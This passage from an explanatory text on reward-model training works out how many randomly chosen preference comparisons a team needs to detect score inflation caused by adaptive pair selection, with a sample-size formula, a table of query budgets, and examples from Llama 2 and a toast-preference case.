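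The size of the reserve depends on the distortion the team needs to detect. Suppose a team can make 20,000 queries and wants to know whether selection has made the scores 20% too large. Half the pairs in the target mix are evenly matched, so they contain no information about the scale. The other half have a predicted gap of 2.4, which implies that 91.7% of people will choose the better reply. If the scores are 20% too large, the true gap is 2.4/1.2 = 2, and only 88.1% will choose it.

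The check therefore has to detect a difference of 3.6 percentage points. With $p_0$ as the predicted share and $p_1$ as the true one, the number of answers needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 \approx 510$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real distortion. Only half the random pairs are lopsided, so the team needs about 1,020 random queries, or 5% of the budget.

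| Inflation to detect | Random queries needed | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,810 | 19% |
| 20% | 1,020 | 5% |
| 50% | 200 | 1% |

The number of queries needed does not depend on the budget. Detecting 20% inflation would take 1,000 queries, which is a fifth of a budget of 5,000 but only 1% of a budget of 100,000. The calculation assumes independent answers, so each query should use a different pair, and the queries should be spread across many annotators.

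After the check, the team can add the random answers in the reserve to the training data. If an adaptively chosen answer gives as much information as two random ones, the team then loses only 2.5% of the information by reserving 5% of the queries. The next round needs a new reserve, because the reward model has already been trained on the old one. In a project like *Llama 2*, with about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches, a check of this size after every batch would use about 1% of the queries.

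A failed check shows that the reward model is overconfident, but not why. Ordinary estimation error has a similar effect to adaptive selection, because the pairs with the largest predicted gaps include many whose gaps the model overestimated by chance. Running the same check on a reward model trained only on random pairs would show how much of the overconfidence comes from adaptive selection.

Random queries are also inefficient for finding distortions in rare kinds of question. In the toast example, when a third of the sampled toasts were clumsy, the model predicted that 42% of people would prefer the teasing toast to the warm one, when in fact 60% did. About 60 answers comparing such toasts would reveal the error, but if those comparisons make up 1% of the target mix, collecting 60 at random takes about 6,000 queries. Setting a quota for each important kind of question and then weighting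 the answers to match the target mix takes fewer queries.
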